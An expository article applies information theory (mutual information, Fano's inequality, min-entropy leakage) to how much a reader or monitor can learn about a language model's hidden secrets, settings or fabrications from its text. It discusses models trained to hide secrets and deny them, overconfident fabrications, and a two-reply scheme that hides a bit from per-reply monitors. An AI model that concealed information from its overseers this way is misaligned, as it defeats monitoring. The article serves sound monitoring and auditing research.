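# Mutual information as a ceiling on what any reader can recover from a language model's output

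## The hidden variable, the text and the reader

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much one variable reveals about another. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text at random according to probabilities learned in training. Those probabilities can depend on things the reader does not see, such as an instruction from the model's operator, a technical setting, or whether the model is making up its answer. The mutual information between such an unseen fact and the text limits how much any reader can learn about that fact from the text. This limit is the same for a person, a statistical program or another language model, however skilled they are.

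The hidden variable S is a property of the model or its situation that influences the text but that the reader does not see. T is the text, C (context) is whatever the reader knows before reading, and Ŝ is the reader's guess at S.

### Secrets, settings and fabrications

Secrets are the most obvious case. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained several models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. Their Taboo models give hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without writing it. Their User Gender models answer personal questions in ways that fit either a male or a female user, but deny knowing the user's gender. Their Secret Side Constraint model receives its secret in the prompt, as an extra instruction encoded in Base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits. The instruction might be to reply in Polish or in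 three sentences. A smaller language model, the auditor, then reads a reply and guesses the secret.

The hidden variable can also be a setting that the experimenter controls, such as sampling temperature, which determines how far a model strays from its most probable next words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes attempts to get Google's Gemini to report its own temperature. When simply asked for it at the default setting, Gemini denied having one. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), four models wrote a sentence and then reported whether their temperature was high or low. Nearly every report was "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. A reader who has seen the prompt therefore learns almost nothing about the temperature from the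 report, though the sentence itself may still contain some information about it.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, studied how to detect fabrication. They put 200 questions to four small open models. Half had checkable answers, and half concerned nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and the like. They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of one sound answer and one fabrication, so 0.5 is chance. Fabrications tend to be wordier, and length alone reached 0.63. Combinations of text features never passed 0.70. When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were, the AUC fell to between 0.28 and 0.36, because confidence was highest on the fabrications. This would mislead a supervisor who takes the stated confidence at face value. A reader who knows about the inversion can reverse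 the ranking and get 0.64 to 0.72. Mutual information includes this reversed signal in full, since it measures dependence of any kind, whether or not the text is sincere.

### Text as a random draw

A language model does not store one reply to each prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

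P(t | s, c) = P(t₁ | s, c) × P(t₂ | t₁, s, c) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂, s, c) × …

The hidden variable S affects the text through these factors. A secret instruction changes what the model conditions on, and further training changes the model's parameters. Temperature τ changes the probabilities directly by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1, so a low τ favours the most likely tokens. Each value of S therefore has its own distribution over texts, and where two of these distributions overlap, the same text could have come from either value.

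Claude Shannon pictured text this way in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. To imitate English, he copied a letter from a random page of a book, turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and copied the letter after it. He then repeated the search with the new letter. The output was gibberish that looked recognisably English, and the resemblance increased when he took longer stretches or whole words into account.

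### Entropy and mutual information

Before reading, the reader is uncertain about S. Entropy measures that uncertainty:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over the values s.

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. A secret word chosen from three equally likely candidates has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a choice among the 20 encoded instructions in Cywiński and colleagues' test set, if equally likely, has about 4.32 bits. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains entropy as the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows the true distribution. Actual readers often know less. For example, Cywiński and colleagues told the Taboo auditor that there was a secret word but didn't list the three candidates.

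Reading a text t changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

P(s | t) = P(s) P(t | s) / P(t), where P(t) = Σ P(s′) P(t | s′).

P(t) is the marginal probability of the text, its probability averaged over all values of the hidden variable. The updated odds have entropy H(S | T = t), and averaging this over all texts, weighted by their probability, gives the conditional entropy H(S|T). Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, illustrates it with a bad telephone line on which Bob mishears some of the symbols Alice sends. The conditional entropy is what Bob still does not know about Alice's message after hearing his version.

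*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) sums up the relation between the two entropies by saying that knowing one variable can never make you more uncertain about another, which is true only on average. A particular text can make a reader more uncertain. If a reader is 90% sure that S = 0 and then sees a text nine times as likely under S = 1, the odds become even and the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Other texts lower the uncertainty enough that the average over all texts does not rise.

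Mutual information is the average reduction:

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

An equivalent form, H(T) − H(T|S), starts from the text: take all the variation in what the model writes and subtract the variation that remains when S is held constant. Written out as a sum, both come to

I(S;T) = Σ P(s,t) log₂ [ P(t | s) / P(t) ]

which is the average, over hidden values and texts, of how much likelier the text is under the true value of S than under the mixture of all values. Witten shows that the quantity is never negative, and that it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed H(S) either, since a reader cannot lose more uncertainty than there was.

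An example from Mason and Anand shows how a text can be independent of the hidden variable. Someone asks a model what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world and not in another. In their formal model the reply depends only on the question, so the distribution over replies is the same in both worlds and the text carries zero bits about whether the study exists. Whether the model is fabricating is a different variable. Mason and Anand argue that a reader cannot reliably detect fabrication from text alone either, and they prove a version of this claim for fabricated replies that look the same to the supervisor in both worlds and take too many resources to check. Such replies may well exist. Over their 200 questions, though, even the length of a reply predicted fabrication better than chance, so the text of the models they tested carried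 some information about it.

For a reader who already knows C, the corresponding quantity is the conditional mutual information:

I(S;T|C) = H(S|C) − H(S|T,C)

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information within each context, averaged over contexts. Its value can depend entirely on what C includes. The Side Constraint model's secret is in its prompt, so for an ideal reader who sees the full prompt, H(S|C) is zero and the reply adds no information about S. Cywiński and colleagues kept the task from being trivial by choosing an auditor that cannot decode Base64.

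### A running example

Let S be 0 or 1 with equal odds. A certain marker word appears in the text with probability 0.6 when S = 1 and with probability 0.4 when S = 0, and nothing else in the text depends on S. All that matters for guessing S is then whether the word is there, and four joint probabilities describe the situation:

| | marker present | marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
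| S = 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The marker turns up in half of all texts. When it does, the odds that S = 1 are 0.30 out of 0.50, or 60%; when it does not, the odds that S = 0 are likewise 60%. Either way the reader is left with a 60:40 uncertainty. Write H(p) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Then

H(S|T) = H(0.4) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.971 bits

I(S;T) = 1 − H(0.4) = 0.029 bits

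The ideal reader knows the true joint distribution and computes the exact odds, and so guesses 1 on seeing the marker and 0 otherwise. This guess is right with probability 0.30 + 0.30 = 60%. A reader who ignores the text and always guesses 1 is right 50% of the time.

The marker word gives the ideal reader only 0.029 bits, even though the reader guesses right 60% of the time, because a coin would also have got most of those guesses right. Shannon used the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so heavy that the received digits are unrelated to the transmitted ones, half of them are still right by chance, but no information passes. The marker word behaves like a line that garbles 40% of its digits.

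### What has to be settled first

Mutual information is defined for a joint distribution, P(s, c, t), which a model alone does not determine. Whoever computes the mutual information must first make several choices, and each one changes the result.

- The odds of each value of S. Experimenters like even odds. If S = 1 in only one conversation out of ten, and the marker word behaves as before, the mutual information drops from 0.029 to 0.0105 bits.
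- The set of prompts. Cywiński and colleagues used ordinary questions, whose replies can give the secret away, and direct demands for the secret, which mostly led to disclosure or refusal. They treat a refusal as containing no information about the secret. Strictly, that requires the rate and the wording of refusals to be the same for every secret. Suppose that half the prompts in a set draw such empty refusals and the other half behave like the running example: the conditional mutual information is then the average, about 0.015 bits.
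- The sampling rule. Cywiński and colleagues drew most replies at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 (always the likeliest token) where they had written the opening of the reply themselves. A different rule means different text probabilities and so a different value. When the temperature is itself the hidden variable, the choice to make is which temperature goes with which value of S.
- What counts as output. It may be one reply or ten, the final answer alone or the reasoning before it as well. It may also include numbers. Mason and Anand had their models export the entropy of each next-token distribution along with the text, and that signal reached an AUC of 0.757. In the running example the effect would be drastic: a reader who sees the probability that the model gave to the marker word, 0.6 or 0.4, knows S outright, and the output carries 1 bit.

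In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study how much a model's written reasoning reveals about a property of its final output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They point out that this amount depends on the model as well as the task, so training can raise or lower it.

### Carrying, extracting, measuring

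Once those choices are made, it helps to distinguish how much information the text carries, how much of it a given reader extracts, and how well anyone can measure either amount.

The text carries I(S;T) bits of information about S, or I(S;T|C) bits for a reader with context C. This amount does not depend on any particular reader's ability. In the running example it is 0.029 bits, even if nobody has ever noticed the marker word.

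How much a reader extracts also depends on the reader. Somebody who overlooks the marker word will be right half the time, and somebody who has its meaning backwards will be right 40% of the time. No one will average more than 60%, and the data processing inequality generalises this limit. Anwar and colleagues trace a practical reader's shortfall to two causes. The reader may misjudge what the model will do given the reasoning it has written, or may fail to recognise the property in question even when it can see the output.

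The running example has a table with four cells, but a real model has far too many possible replies to list, so the marginal probability P(t) usually has to be estimated from a sample. Anwar and colleagues, estimating the information between reasoning and output, average over 16 reasoning traces per prompt and note that this gives a lower bound on the true value. A low estimate may therefore mean that the text carries little information or that the method missed much of the information it carries. Similarly, a reader who gets 50% on a balanced test may have been given text that is independent of S, or may have been looking at the wrong words.

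## Why no reader can exceed the ceiling

The 60% limit in the running example has a counterpart for any text, however complicated. It rests on a single assumption: the reader's guess depends on the hidden variable only through the text. Information theorists write this as a chain,

S → T → Ŝ

where the arrows mean that, for a given text, the guess has the same probabilities whatever the value of S: P(ŝ | t, s) = P(ŝ | t).

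This allows the reader to translate the text, count its commas, consult linguists, toss a coin, or run a classifier trained on a million labelled replies from the same model. The labelled replies show how S affects text in general, which the ideal reader already knows, but they contain no information about the value of S behind this particular text. The chain breaks only when the reader also receives something else connected with S, such as the operator's prompt or a second reply from the same model. A ceiling for that reader has to account for the extra source too.

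### The data processing inequality

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. The information that two things together give about S equals the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds for someone who already has the first. For the text and the guess, taken in both orders, this gives

I(S; T, Ŝ) = I(S;T) + I(S;Ŝ|T)

I(S; T, Ŝ) = I(S;Ŝ) + I(S;T|Ŝ)

By assumption, the guess has nothing to do with S once the text is fixed, so I(S;Ŝ|T) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves

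I(S;Ŝ) = I(S;T) − I(S;T|Ŝ) ≤ I(S;T)

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data processing inequality: no operation on the text alone can increase its information about S. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, take a shorter route to the same result. Somebody who has only the guess is at least as uncertain about S as somebody who has both the guess and the text, and for the second person the guess is redundant. Hence H(S|Ŝ) ≥ H(S|T).

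The subtracted term, I(S;T|Ŝ), is the information about S in the text that the reader's guess loses. Suppose a careless reader of the running example notices the marker word in only half of the texts that contain it, and guesses 1 after noticing it and 0 otherwise. This reader guesses 1 in 30% of the cases where S = 1 and in 20% of those where S = 0, and is right 55% of the time. The guess carries 0.0097 bits of information about S. The text carries 0.029 bits, and a reader who noticed every marker would keep all of them. The careless reader loses 0.019 bits, which no further processing of the guess can recover.

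The inequality also applies to each stage of a longer process. If one program summarises a reply and another classifies the summary, the summary contains no more information about S than the reply, and the classification contains no more than the summary.

### From bits to error rates

Robert Fano of MIT found in 1952 how to turn a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose you know a reader's guess and want to find out the true value of S, which has K possible values. You could first ask whether the guess is right. If the reader errs with probability Pₑ, the answer is worth at most H(Pₑ) bits. If the guess is right, you are done. If it is wrong, K − 1 values remain, and settling which one is true takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. This second step is necessary only a fraction Pₑ of the time, so

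H(S|Ŝ) ≤ H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(K − 1)

To make this a proof, let E be 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. Since S and Ŝ together determine E, adding E changes nothing, and H(S|Ŝ) = H(E|Ŝ) + H(S|Ŝ,E). The first term is at most H(Pₑ), and the second at most Pₑ log₂(K − 1). The data processing inequality then allows H(S|T) in place of H(S|Ŝ), which is at least as large. Subtracting from H(S) gives Fano's inequality in the form that matters here:

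I(S;T) ≥ H(S) − H(Pₑ) − Pₑ log₂(K − 1)

For a yes-or-no variable with even odds, H(S) is 1 bit and the last term is zero, so the text must carry at least 1 − H(Pₑ) bits. Anwar and colleagues calculated this minimum for accuracies of 70%, 90% and 99%. The other rows follow from the same formula.

| Accuracy | Information the text must carry, at least |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
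| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.989 bits |

Raising a reader's accuracy from 50% to 70% requires 0.119 bits, and raising it from 70% to 90% requires another 0.412. The entropy curve is nearly flat around even odds and very steep near certainty, so a reader can guess slightly better than chance with almost no information but needs most of the bit to guess reliably. The running example matches the 60% row exactly.

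The table is only valid for even odds. If S = 1 in one conversation out of ten, H(S) is 0.469 bits, and a reader who always guesses 0 is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Accordingly, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.469 − H(0.1) = 0 bits for 90% accuracy. For 99% accuracy, the minimum is 0.388 bits, compared with 0.919 at even odds.

A reader needs more bits when there are more possible values. If the 20 encoded instructions in Cywiński and colleagues' test set are equally likely, a reader needs at least 1.20 bits to name the right one half the time and 3.43 bits to name it 90% of the time. A near miss is often good enough, and Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for that case. If the reader may list five instructions and succeeds when the right one is among them, 90% success requires at least 1.37 bits.

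Many papers use a simpler form for K equally likely values, Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K. It is only slightly weaker when K is large. With 1 bit of information about the 20 instructions, it gives a minimum error of 53.7%, against 54.8% for the full version. For two values it becomes Pₑ ≥ −I, which is useless because an error probability can't be negative. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full version in that case.

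One can also calculate a limit on accuracy from the amount of information. If the text carries 0.1 bits about a fair yes-or-no variable, H(Pₑ) must be at least 0.9 bits. The error rate is then at least 31.6%, so no reader can average above 68.4% accuracy.

The ideal reader also has a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists the known bounds of this kind. The simplest is that the ideal reader's error is at most ½ H(S|T), with the entropy in bits. Suppose S has two values and a text leaves the odds at p to 1 − p, with p the smaller. The ideal reader then errs with probability p. The entropy curve H(p) rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½ and lies above the straight line between those points, so H(p) ≥ 2p. Averaging over texts gives the bound. With 0.1 bits of mutual information, the ideal reader's error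 is therefore at most 45% and its accuracy at least 55%. It is unclear who found this bound first. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) mentions Kovalevskij in 1965 and three later, independent derivations.

Between 55% and 68.4%, the exact figure depends on whether a few texts give S away or many texts hint at it.

Fano's inequality can also turn a reader's score into a lower bound on how much information the text carries. A score of 90% on a large balanced test shows that the text carries at least about 0.53 bits, whatever method the reader used. A low score doesn't show that the text carries little information. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) apply this reasoning to embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a sentence internally. They trained decoders to recover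 the words of a sentence from its embedding and used the success rate as a lower bound on the information preserved.

The formula assumes that all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, which can make its estimate too high. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and one of them makes up 5% of all text. A decoder that ignores the embedding and always answers with that token is right 5% of the time. From that score, the formula gives about 0.49 bits per token for the information in the embedding, although the correct figure could be zero. Estimating information from a decoder's score therefore requires the true entropy H(S), which for real tokens is well below log₂ 50,000.

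### A bound on the gain in accuracy

Fano's inequality limits accuracy itself. Often the more interesting quantity is how much the text adds to what a reader could have guessed without it. Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal readers, one who sees the context and the text and one who sees the context alone. They prove that the gain in accuracy from the text satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 I(S;T|C)), with the information in nats.

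The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the text changes the reader's probabilities for S. If q is the reader's probability distribution over S before reading and p is the distribution after, the divergence is D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)]. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as p moves away from q. Its average over texts and contexts is exactly the conditional mutual information.

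The ideal reader is right with probability max q before reading and max p after. Let s* be the most likely value after reading. Since max q is at least q(s*), the difference max p − max q is at most p(s*) − q(s*), which Anwar and colleagues bound by the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|p(s) − q(s)|. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by √(2D(p‖q)). The average of D over outputs is I, and the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, so reading raises the ideal reader's probability of being right by at most √(2I) on average.

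This bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Both p and q add up to 1, so whatever some values gain in probability, others must lose. The gains therefore make up exactly half of Σ|p(s) − q(s)|, a quantity that statisticians call the total variation distance. The rise at s* is only one of the gains, so it cannot exceed that half. Pinsker's inequality in the form that Scarlett and Cevher give, D ≥ 2 × (total variation)², then leads to

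gain ≤ √(I(S;T|C)/2)

In the running example the text carries 0.0201 nats. The ideal reader goes from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.10. The first bound allows 0.20 and the second 0.1003. At 0.1 bits with even odds, the first bound would permit an accuracy of 87.2%, the second 68.6%, and Fano's inequality 68.4%. For a fair yes-or-no variable Fano is always at least as good as either, but the square-root bound works with any number of values and any starting odds, and nobody has to know H(S) to use it. (For two equally likely values, total variation between the two distributions over texts even gives the ceiling exactly.)

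A square root shrinks much more slowly than the number under it, so a text with only 0.01 bits about S may still raise accuracy by up to 5.9 points, and one with 0.0001 bits by up to 0.59 points. An estimate of zero bits, with a margin of error of 0.01 bits, therefore doesn't rule out a reader with 55% accuracy.

The gain can also be zero when the mutual information is positive. If S = 1 in one conversation out of ten, the marker word carries 0.0105 bits and the bound allows a gain of up to 0.060. But seeing the marker only raises the probability of S = 1 from 10% to 14%, so the ideal reader still guesses 0 every time.

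### Several outputs from the same model

A reader who can collect n outputs, all produced under the same value of S, gets more chances. Suppose the outputs are independent given S, as when a model answers the same prompt in n separate conversations and nothing else that varies is common to them. The joint entropy of the outputs is at most the sum of their separate entropies, while their joint entropy given S is exactly the sum of the separate conditional entropies. Subtracting one from the other,

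I(S; T₁, …, Tₙ) ≤ I(S;T₁) + … + I(S;Tₙ)

So n outputs of the same kind carry at most n times the information of one, and never more than H(S). They usually carry less than n times as much because later outputs partly repeat the information in earlier ones. In the running example, one output carries 0.0290 bits and two carry 0.0569 bits, slightly less than twice as much.

Given several outputs, the ideal reader in that example counts the texts that contain a marker. It guesses 1 if more than half do and guesses at random if exactly half do.

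| Outputs | Limit on information | Accuracy that Fano's inequality permits | Ideal reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 bits | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.058 bits | 64.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.290 bits | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 100% | 97.8% |

The second output does not help the reader guess. If it agrees with the first, the reader makes the same guess with more confidence, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again. At 100 outputs, n times the single-output value would be 2.9 bits, which exceeds H(S), so the limit is H(S).

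Dividing the information needed for a given accuracy by the information in each output gives a lower limit on how many outputs a reader needs. In the running example, 90% accuracy requires 0.531 bits and each output carries 0.029 bits, so a reader needs at least 19 outputs. The ideal reader needs about 40.

What governs the error in the long run is a different quantity. Sason and Verdú cite a result by Kanaya and Han that, for independent outputs, the ideal reader's error shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the Chernoff information. For two values of S this is

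C* = −log₂ min Σ P(t | S=1)^α P(t | S=0)^(1−α)

where the sum runs over texts and the minimum over α between 0 and 1. The Chernoff information measures how little the two text distributions overlap. In the running example it comes to 0.0294 bits, so that after many outputs each further one multiplies the error by roughly 2^(−0.0294), or 0.98.

### How many outputs does a reader need?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, state a much stronger lower limit. According to their theorem, a reader who wants an error of at most ε needs at least

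log₂(1/ε) / I

outputs, where I is the most information that a single output can carry, in bits. They state this for hidden variables of every kind, including yes-or-no ones.

A simple case refutes it. Let S be a fair coin flip, and let the model print the result. One output carries 1 bit, and a reader who has seen it is never wrong. Yet the formula gives ten outputs for an error of 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and twenty for an error of 2^(−20).

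The proof starts soundly. Fano's inequality for a yes-or-no variable gives H(Pₑ) ≥ H(S) − I(S; T₁, …, Tₙ), and Kaneko and Baldwin replace the last term with its upper limit, nI. They then note that H(Pₑ) is less than log₂(1/ε) when the error is at most ε, which is correct for small ε, and conclude that nI ≥ log₂(1/ε). That does not follow. What follows is

nI ≥ H(S) − H(Pₑ) ≥ H(S) − log₂(1/ε)

Here log₂(1/ε) is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains after reading. It should be subtracted from H(S), but the proof uses it as the amount of information the reader must collect. In the coin example, H(S) − log₂(1/ε) is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, which gives no constraint. The correct bound for a fair yes-or-no variable is n ≥ (1 − H(ε))/I, and its right-hand side approaches 1/I as ε goes to zero.

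The theorem also fails in the running example, where each output gives only a faint hint. This case is more realistic than the coin example, since real outputs seldom reveal everything at once. For 90% accuracy, the formula gives a minimum of 115 outputs, but about 40 are enough.

The formula log₂(1/ε)/I is a reasonable approximation for weak signals and very small errors ε, but it is not a lower limit. When each text shifts the odds on a fair yes-or-no variable only slightly, the Chernoff information nearly equals the mutual information (0.0294 and 0.0290 bits in the running example). The number of outputs the ideal reader needs then grows roughly as log₂(1/ε)/I as ε becomes very small. When one output reveals S completely, the two text distributions do not overlap and the Chernoff information is infinite.

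For K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the limit

n ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

and this one is sound if the outputs are independent given S. Their derivation states that n outputs carry exactly n times the information of one, where only "at most" is true, but "at most" is all the argument needs. If K is large enough, the numerator exceeds log₂(1/ε) and the disputed formula becomes true, though weaker than the limit it came from. For ε = 2^(−10), this takes about 2,060 equally likely values. A hidden paragraph easily has that many possible values; a hidden yes or no has two.

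Another difficulty arises when the reader chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem covers such readers, and its per-output maximum uses the initial odds on S. Scarlett and Cevher, who prove an adaptive version of the sum rule, warn that a variable that starts with even odds may no longer have them once the reader has chosen a prompt.

Suppose S is one of four equally likely words, split into two pairs. One prompt asks which pair contains the word. The reply is blank one time in five and otherwise correct, so it carries 0.8 bits. Other prompts ask about a single word, such as "is it the first?", and the model always answers correctly. At the start, such an answer carries 0.811 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is yes one time in four, and no other prompt in the set yields more. But a reader who already knows the pair gets a full bit from it. Asking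 about the pair first and then about a word in it yields 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.811 = 1.76 bits on average, which is more than twice 0.811. For a reader who chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, the most one output can yield must therefore be calculated from the probabilities at the time of asking.

### What the reader already knows

"Any reader" means any reader with the same side information. The one-time pad, a cipher that Shannon proved unbreakable in the 1940s, shows how much the ceiling depends on that information. Let S and the key be independent fair bits. The model writes 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

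| S | key | text | probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Whichever text appears, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(S;T) = 0. A reader without the key therefore guesses S correctly 50% of the time, regardless of skill or computing power. The text and the key together determine S, so I(S;T|key) = 1 bit, and a reader who has both can recover S every time with little skill.

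This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the child's guess depends on the key as well as the text, and the chain is now S → (T, key) → Ŝ. Scarlett and Cevher prove the inequality in this form too. The ceiling for the key holder is

I(S; T, key) = I(S; key) + I(S;T|key) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

The key and the text carry information about S only when combined. The same reasoning gives I(S;Ŝ|C) ≤ I(S;T|C) for any context C and every reader who knows C.

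Perfect secrecy requires a perfectly random key. If the key is 0 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the text equals S 60% of the time and carries 0.029 bits of information about S. This is the same as the running example, with "1" in place of the marker word.

The pad also shows why the sum rule for several outputs needs independence. Suppose the model writes a random bit in its first reply and, in its second, repeats that bit if S = 0 or writes the opposite bit if S = 1. Each reply alone is a fair coin toss and carries no information about S. Together they carry a full bit, because the first reply is the key that decrypts the second. An evaluator who finds no information about S in any single reply therefore cannot conclude that the whole conversation carries none.

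Side information can also reduce what the text adds, as the Side Constraint model's prompt does for an ideal reader. The Base64 coding in that prompt is not a one-time pad, because it has no secret key. An auditor who cannot decode it lacks a skill, not information. Ordinary encryption with a short key falls between Base64 and a one-time pad, since the text may contain information that no feasible computation can extract.

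A reader's score and a ceiling are comparable only if both refer to the same side information. If a reader does better than a correctly calculated ceiling on a large enough test, the reader must have got information about S from something besides the text. A common cause is a test set in which certain prompts occur mostly with one value of S, so a reader who sees the prompts can score well without looking at the replies. The same ceiling applies to a fresh copy of the model that wrote the text, if the copy sees only the text. The original still has the secret instruction in its context, so it already has the answer.

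## Equal mutual information, unequal chances of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average over texts, so two models can have the same mutual information even if one occasionally prints its whole secret and the other never reveals more than a small part. A reader who gets a single guess is much more likely to guess the whole secret from the first model's output.

Suppose the secret S is an access code of 20 binary digits. All 2^20 codes, about a million, are equally likely, so H(S) is 20 bits. Information theorists call any rule that turns a hidden value into an output, possibly at random, a channel. Here are two:

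- Channel A prints the whole code one time in ten and otherwise prints a blank.
- Channel B always prints the first two digits of the code and nothing else.

Under A, the reader's uncertainty falls from 20 bits to zero one time in ten and otherwise stays at 20, an average reduction of 2 bits. Under B, it falls to 18 bits every time. Both channels carry exactly 2 bits, but the ideal reader of A names the right code 10% of the time, while the ideal reader of B has to guess among the 2^18 codes that still fit and is right 0.0004% of the time.

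Fano's inequality uses only the 2 bits, so it gives both channels the same limit on the chance of a correct guess, which is 15% in the simple form and 12.8% in the full one. Nobody can lower the full limit without knowing more about the channel, because some channels reach it. For example, a channel also carries 2 bits if it prints a single code that is correct 12.8% of the time and a random wrong code otherwise.

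Channel B gives the ideal reader the lowest accuracy possible with two bits of mutual information. Entropy is an average of −log₂ p, so it is never less than −log₂ of the largest probability. If a text leaves the reader with h bits of uncertainty, the best guess is therefore right with probability at least 2^(−h). Averaged over texts, the ideal reader's accuracy is at least 2^(−H(S|T)), which is 2^(−18) here and equals the accuracy under B. With two bits of information about a 20-bit secret, the ideal reader's accuracy can thus be anywhere from 0.0004% to 12.8%.

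*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) illustrates this point with two short programs that take a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and prints "1" otherwise. The second always prints the secret's last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the second program leaks more, 9 bits compared with 8.17. Yet a reader of its output guesses the whole secret correctly with probability 2^(−55), while a reader of the first program's output does so with probability 1/8.

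*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies that this comparison depends on how likely each secret is. If the secret is never a multiple of 8, the all-or-nothing program always prints "1", and the secret is easier to guess from the copying program's output. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Smith's objection, because when all secrets are equally likely, mutual information still ranks the two programs in the wrong order for a reader with one guess.

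### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's solution was to start from the guess itself. He defines the vulnerability of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, before and after reading:

V(S) = max P(s)

V(S|T) = Σ P(t) max P(s | t)

where each maximum runs over the values s. V(S|T) is simply the ideal reader's accuracy. To express vulnerability in bits, Smith uses −log₂ V(S), known as the min-entropy. The min-entropy leakage is the amount by which reading lowers it:

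log₂ [ V(S|T) / V(S) ]

One bit of min-entropy leakage means the text doubles the chance of a correct first guess. Channel A raises that chance from 2^(−20) to about 0.1, a leakage of 16.7 bits. Channel B multiplies it by four, a leakage of 2 bits. In the running example, the text raises the chance from 50% to 60%, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.263 bits, while the mutual information is 0.029 bits.

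Min-entropy leakage does not count information that leaves the best guess unchanged. When S = 1 in only one conversation out of ten, the marker word never changes the ideal reader's guess, so its min-entropy leakage is zero even though the mutual information is 0.0105 bits. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes this as a general limitation of min-entropy leakage, which essentially disregards whatever the output reveals about the less likely values.

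### Readers with other aims

A reader may want something other than the exact secret on the first try. A gain function g(w, s) describes what the reader wants, by assigning a value to making the guess w when the truth is s. It might give credit for a near miss, for part of the secret, or for including the secret in a list of three. The reader's best expected gain is

without the text: max Σ P(s) g(w, s)

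with the text: Σ P(t) max Σ P(s | t) g(w, s)

where each maximum runs over guesses w and the sum after it over values s. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the second quantity divided by the first. If g is 1 for the exact secret and 0 for everything else, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage.

Changing the reader's aim can reverse the ranking of the two channels. A reader who wants just the first two digits of the code gets them every time from B, but only 32.5% of the time from A (10% from disclosures, plus correct guesses in a quarter of the other 90%). Without help, a thief who can keep trying codes until the lock opens needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and B reduces that number more than A does.

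| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Whole code right on the first guess | 10% | 0.0004% |
| First two digits right | 32.5% | 100% |
| Average attempts to find the code | 472,000 | 131,000 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 16.7 bits | 2 bits |

A poorly chosen gain function can make an insecure channel look safe. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) discuss a channel that tosses a coin and prints either the secret or the secret with every binary digit flipped. If a reader is scored on the share of digits guessed correctly, the best average score is 50% with or without the text. Yet the text narrows the secret to two possibilities, so the reader can guess it within two attempts.

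### A limit for every aim

One number bounds the leakage for all these readers at once. It is the min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage that a channel has under any starting odds on S. Even odds always attain it, and it equals

log₂ Σ max P(t | s)

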